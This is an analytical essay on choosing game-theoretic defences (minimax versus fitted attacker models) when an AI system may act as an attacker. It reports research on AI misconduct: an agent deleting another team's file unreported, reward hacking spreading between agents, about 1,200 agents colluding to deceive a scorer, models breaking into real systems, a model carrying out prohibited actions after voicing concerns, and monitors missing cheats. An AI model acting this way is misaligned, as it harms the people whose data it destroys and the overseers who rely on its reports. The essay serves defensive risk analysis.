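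### Harm without a lasting goal

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that an incoherent advanced system could still be dangerous, even if its conflicting aims undermined its own plans, because people undermine themselves too and still control the fate of gorillas. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay behind Hägele and colleagues' study, likewise rejects the idea that most work on AI risk assumes machines more coherent than people.

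To carry out an attack, a system needs a stable goal only for as long as the attack takes. Suppose a system attacks target A under some instructions and target B under others, and each time chooses as well as a perfect attacker would. It has no lasting preference between the targets, which makes its next target harder to predict but its attacks no less harmful.

Inconsistent errors offer some protection when an attack requires many steps and one mistake ruins it, but much less when the attacker can easily try again. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduced variance. An attacker could use this method when planning an attack, but Hägele and colleagues point out that it is impractical for irreversible actions in the world.

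The lasting goal may also belong to the system's user. Abels and colleagues gave their models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, and the preferences they inferred from the games broadly matched the instructions (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). The match was sometimes much worse. When models were told to care only about the environment, the average weight inferred for it was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. So even an analyst who knew exactly what the user wanted would need to observe how the system pursued it in a similar setting.

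## Deciding whether such a model suits a learned system

Researchers tested opponent models in games, a port and parks that had some helpful features. Depending on the setting, the defender knew the payoffs, faced many separate attackers whose habits changed slowly, had records of the attackers' choices, or could survive being wrong about one attacker. No setting had all of these features; Boston's port, for instance, had no recorded attacks.

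A learned system can be the attacker in two ways. Someone may use it to carry out an attack, or it may do damage while working for the defender's organisation. In the second case, the targets are whatever the system could harm, and coverage is the chance that a check stops it.

### Known payoffs

Organisations can usually estimate their own losses, as risk analysts did for the Port of Boston, but the attacker's payoffs are harder to estimate. If a person directs the system, that person's aims are a reasonable starting point. If the system does harm while doing ordinary work, its instructions may give very little indication of what it will sacrifice to finish the task.

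*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report. To predict this, a modeller would need to know how much weight the agent gives to other people's files compared with finishing its task, and that weight can't be found in the task itself.

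When the attacker's aims are a mystery, the minimax defence remains available, because it needs only the defender's own losses.

### Many independent attackers

Suppose a company gives 50 copies of an agent one job each, and each copy has a 5% chance of making a damaging error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 avoid it is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one error is about 92%. Suppose instead that the error depends on the day's instructions, which all the copies share. On 5% of days the wording triggers the error in every copy, and on other days no copy makes it.

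| In 50 jobs | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 92% | 5% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | practically zero | 5% |

The average error rate is the same in both situations, so the company can't use it to work out which one it is in. If one error would be a disaster, independent errors are worse, because at least one will almost certainly happen. But if the company relies on copies to check each other's work, shared errors are worse. Three checkers that each miss 5% of problems will all miss the same one in only 1 of 8,000 cases if their errors are independent, but in 1 of 20 if they always miss the same problems.

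Shared errors also weaken the evidence behind a fitted parameter. If any two attacks have a correlation of ρ, then n attacks carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 100 attacks are worth fewer than five. The earlier estimate of λ = 0.48 had a standard error of 0.24 on the assumption that the 100 attackers were independent. With this correlation the standard error would be about 1.1, and the data would hardly constrain λ at all.

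Agents can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if they saw one that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on isolated agents could therefore be far too low for a group.

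Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. Quantal response and SUQR normally predict that more effective guarding deters attacks, and neither has a term for attackers who pick up an idea from a failed attempt. Rejection is a much milder consequence than arrest, though, so the result doesn't show that penalties fail to deter agents.

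Keeping agents apart may be difficult. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An analyst who treated them as 1,200 independent observations would have made a serious error.

### A stable population

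Poachers usually take a season or more to change their habits in response to prices, policy or patrols, whereas a developer can replace every copy of a model in a day. Small changes in training may also have wide effects. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), contaminating 1% to 5% of a model's data was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas.

An estimate goes out of date sooner when models improve faster. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from the AI developer Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate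 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a six-month-old measurement is about as outdated as an eleven-month-old one would have been before.

The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

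METR measured general capability, not skill at choosing targets, and nobody has shown how quickly λ rises as models improve. But in the two-target game, λ would only need to rise from 0.48 to 1.08, slightly more than double, to eliminate the advantage that the plan with 77.5% coverage of A has over minimax.

### Data from the right system and setting

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, shows how poorly one model's behaviour predicts another's. It compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company also differed. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

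A defender who fitted an opponent model to Opus 5 would have overestimated cheating by Opus 5.5 more than threefold. But newer models don't always behave better, so adjusting old estimates downwards would also be a mistake. A model's good result on one test doesn't carry over to others either. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, but cheated more than the OpenAI and Anthropic models that did best on the cheating test.

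Defenders need to know where a model cheats, and an average over scenarios can hide this. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in each. Someone whose work resembles the one bad scenario would see the first model cheat every time. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful for this purpose than the overall ranking.

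The cheating rates also depend on what the testers can detect. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in records of what agents wrote and did. This monitor could miss cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly describes its figures as what its tool detected, not as a definite statement about any model. Systems may also act differently when tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

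### Failures the defender can survive

Some failures of learned systems are tolerable, like a ranger patrol sent to the wrong square, but others are serious enough that even a very low error rate may be too high. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate applied independently to each job, 50 jobs would include at least one cheat about a third of the time. For Opus 5.5, Gray Swan's interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so under the same assumption the chance of at least one cheat in 50 jobs would be between 45% and 98%.

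Each failure can do more damage even if failures don't become more common, and a defender who tracks only the failure rate would miss this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more harm.

When failures are very rare, their overall rate may be nearly meaningless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious beyond these four, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. But all four happened in tests from the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models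 to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation. A useful rate would measure how often a model attacks a real system in that situation, and neither search provides it.

Sometimes the main reason for confidence in a system is that it isn't yet capable enough to do much harm. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, as of July. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

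Assurance based on limited capability has to be renewed as capabilities grow, and faster progress leaves less time for this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A defender who departs from minimax because the attacker can't find the best response also relies on limited capability.

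### How likely a best responder has to be

A defender doesn't always need to know how the weaker attackers behave. In the two-target game, suppose the attacker is a best responder with probability b. Otherwise it is either Nature, which strikes each target half the time, or a quantal attacker, who sees the coverage and compares expected payoffs. If b is at least 3/7 (about 43%), the minimax defence is the best plan however the remaining probability is divided between them.

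To see why, start from the minimax coverage of 10/14 and raise the coverage of A by a small amount d.

- A best responder strikes B, where the expected loss rises by 4d.
- Against Nature, the expected loss falls by 3d.
- A quantal attacker now finds B more attractive than A, so it strikes A at most half the time. Strikes on A are the ones that have become less costly, so the defender saves no more than it would against Nature.

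The expected loss therefore changes by at least

4bd − 3(1 − b)d = (7b − 3)d,

which can't be negative if b is 3/7 or more. Lowering the coverage of A doesn't help either. A best responder then strikes A, Nature strikes it as often as before, and a quantal attacker strikes it at least half the time, so the loss rises against all three.

When b is below 3/7, the best coverage and the saving depend heavily on how the rest is divided. Suppose b is 30%. If the remaining 70% is Nature, the defender should guard A all the time, which cuts the expected loss from 2.86 to 2.60. If the remaining 70% is a quantal attacker with λ = 0.5, the best coverage of A is only about 0.74, and the saving over minimax is about 0.01. Few defenders would collect data, fit a model and accept a larger worst-case loss for so small a saving.

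The threshold depends on the payoffs and on what Nature does. If Nature struck A 80% of the time, the threshold would be 64%. The argument fails for attackers who don't compare expected payoffs, such as those SUQR describes. But once b reaches 5/7 (about 71%), minimax is the best plan in this game whatever the other attackers do, even if they always strike A.

Nobody can measure b precisely for a learned system. Any estimate of b should include the chance that an operator gives the system a program for computing best responses, since the earlier tests of strategic depth mostly left such tools out. A defender who thinks an operator will probably do this can use the minimax defence in a game like this one, without estimating λ.

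### Assuming a best response

Planning for a perfect opponent is attractive when the opponent may improve overnight. The defender doesn't have to refit a model after each new release, and an attacker gains nothing by feigning weakness, because a minimax plan doesn't depend on what the attacker does. The defender's loss from using minimax can also be small. In the two-target game, minimax gives up only 0.09 per attack against a quantal attacker with λ = 0.5.

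The avoidable loss from using minimax can also be large. It is about 30% of the minimax loss if the real danger is accidents that strike each target equally often. It can be even larger when the game isn't zero-sum, as in the three-target example from Jiang and colleagues.

The Stackelberg plan also assumes a best response, but in that example it did very badly if the attacker preferred a target other than the one the defender expected. When a system's aims are unclear, assuming a best response is therefore safe only if that means using minimax.

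### Treating failures as accidents

Most reported failures of AI agents don't look like attacks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports from users. Overeagerness is the largest category, at 43%, and 79% of the incidents did negligible or minor damage. The reports are unverified and a language model sorted them, so they give only a rough picture. But if they are typical, an organisation may gain more from backups, narrower permissions and clearer instructions than from game theory.

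Game theory becomes relevant when failures change in response to the defence. For example, an agent that can't complete a task by one route may try another. The Decoder describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity exercises and then carrying them out anyway, which is hard to call accidental. Anthropic's explanation for the break-ins by its models, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), includes both a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

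An organisation can test whether a learned system's failures shift in response to its checks by strengthening the checks in one place and seeing whether failures increase elsewhere. If they do, treating the failures as accidents will lead the organisation to protect the wrong things. If they don't, the accident model is probably adequate for now, though a more capable version of the system might respond differently.

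### Using a fitted model with a limit on losses

A defender can also use what it has learned about the attacker while limiting its loss if it is wrong. In the two-target game, if the defender covers A more than minimax does, its worst-case loss is four times the coverage of A, so a defender willing to risk a loss of 3 can cover A 75% of the time. Against a quantal attacker with λ = 0.5, its expected loss is then 2.78. Compared with minimax, this plan achieves about 82% of the saving that the best plan against that attacker would, with only 59% of the increase in worst-case loss.

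This approach seems most reasonable when incidents are frequent, each does limited damage, and the data come from the system in use. It is less attractive when incidents are rare. The gain here is only 0.08 per attack and the extra risk is 0.14, so the defender has to be about 65% sure of the model to expect a net gain. That confidence is hard to justify with a handful of correlated observations.

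The limit also holds only if the list of targets is complete. Suppose the defender has overlooked a third target, where an unguarded strike costs 8. That target is never guarded, so every strike there costs 8, although the defender believed its average loss could never exceed 3. If the target had been on the list, the minimax defence would have divided the guard between it and A and held the expected loss to 4.44. A capable system may well find routes that its designers never considered, and the minimax defence doesn't protect against those either. Looking for missing targets may therefore be more useful than improving the estimate of λ.

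### Questions for choosing a model

The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. **What could the system damage, and how much would each loss cost?** Include targets that nobody has attacked yet. Without this list, the defender can't calculate even the minimax defence.
2. **Would any single failure be unacceptable?** If so, reduce that loss or remove the system's access before choosing a model. Randomised coverage leaves some chance of failure.
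3. **Do failures move when the defence changes?** If they stay where they are, model them as Nature, but check whether they share a cause.
4. **How likely is a best responder, counting any tools an operator could add?** Compare the answer with the threshold for the actual payoffs. Above it, use minimax.
5. **Can the attacker see the coverage?** If it can, consider quantal response or SUQR. If it has to guess, a quantal level model is more suitable, provided the plan will stay secret.
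6. **Do the data come from this version of the system, with the same instructions and tools, facing similar choices?** If not, collect new data or use minimax.
7. **How many of the observations are independent?** A thousand runs of one prompt may count as only a few.
8. **Does the fitted model predict choices when the wording, stakes or coverage change?** If it fails these tests, the system's goals may depend on context, and a single λ will mislead.
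9. **How much more than the minimax loss can the defender afford?** Set that limit before looking at the savings the model promises.
10. **What will end the use of this model?** A new version, new tools or losses above the forecast should each send the defender back to minimax until someone has repeated the tests.
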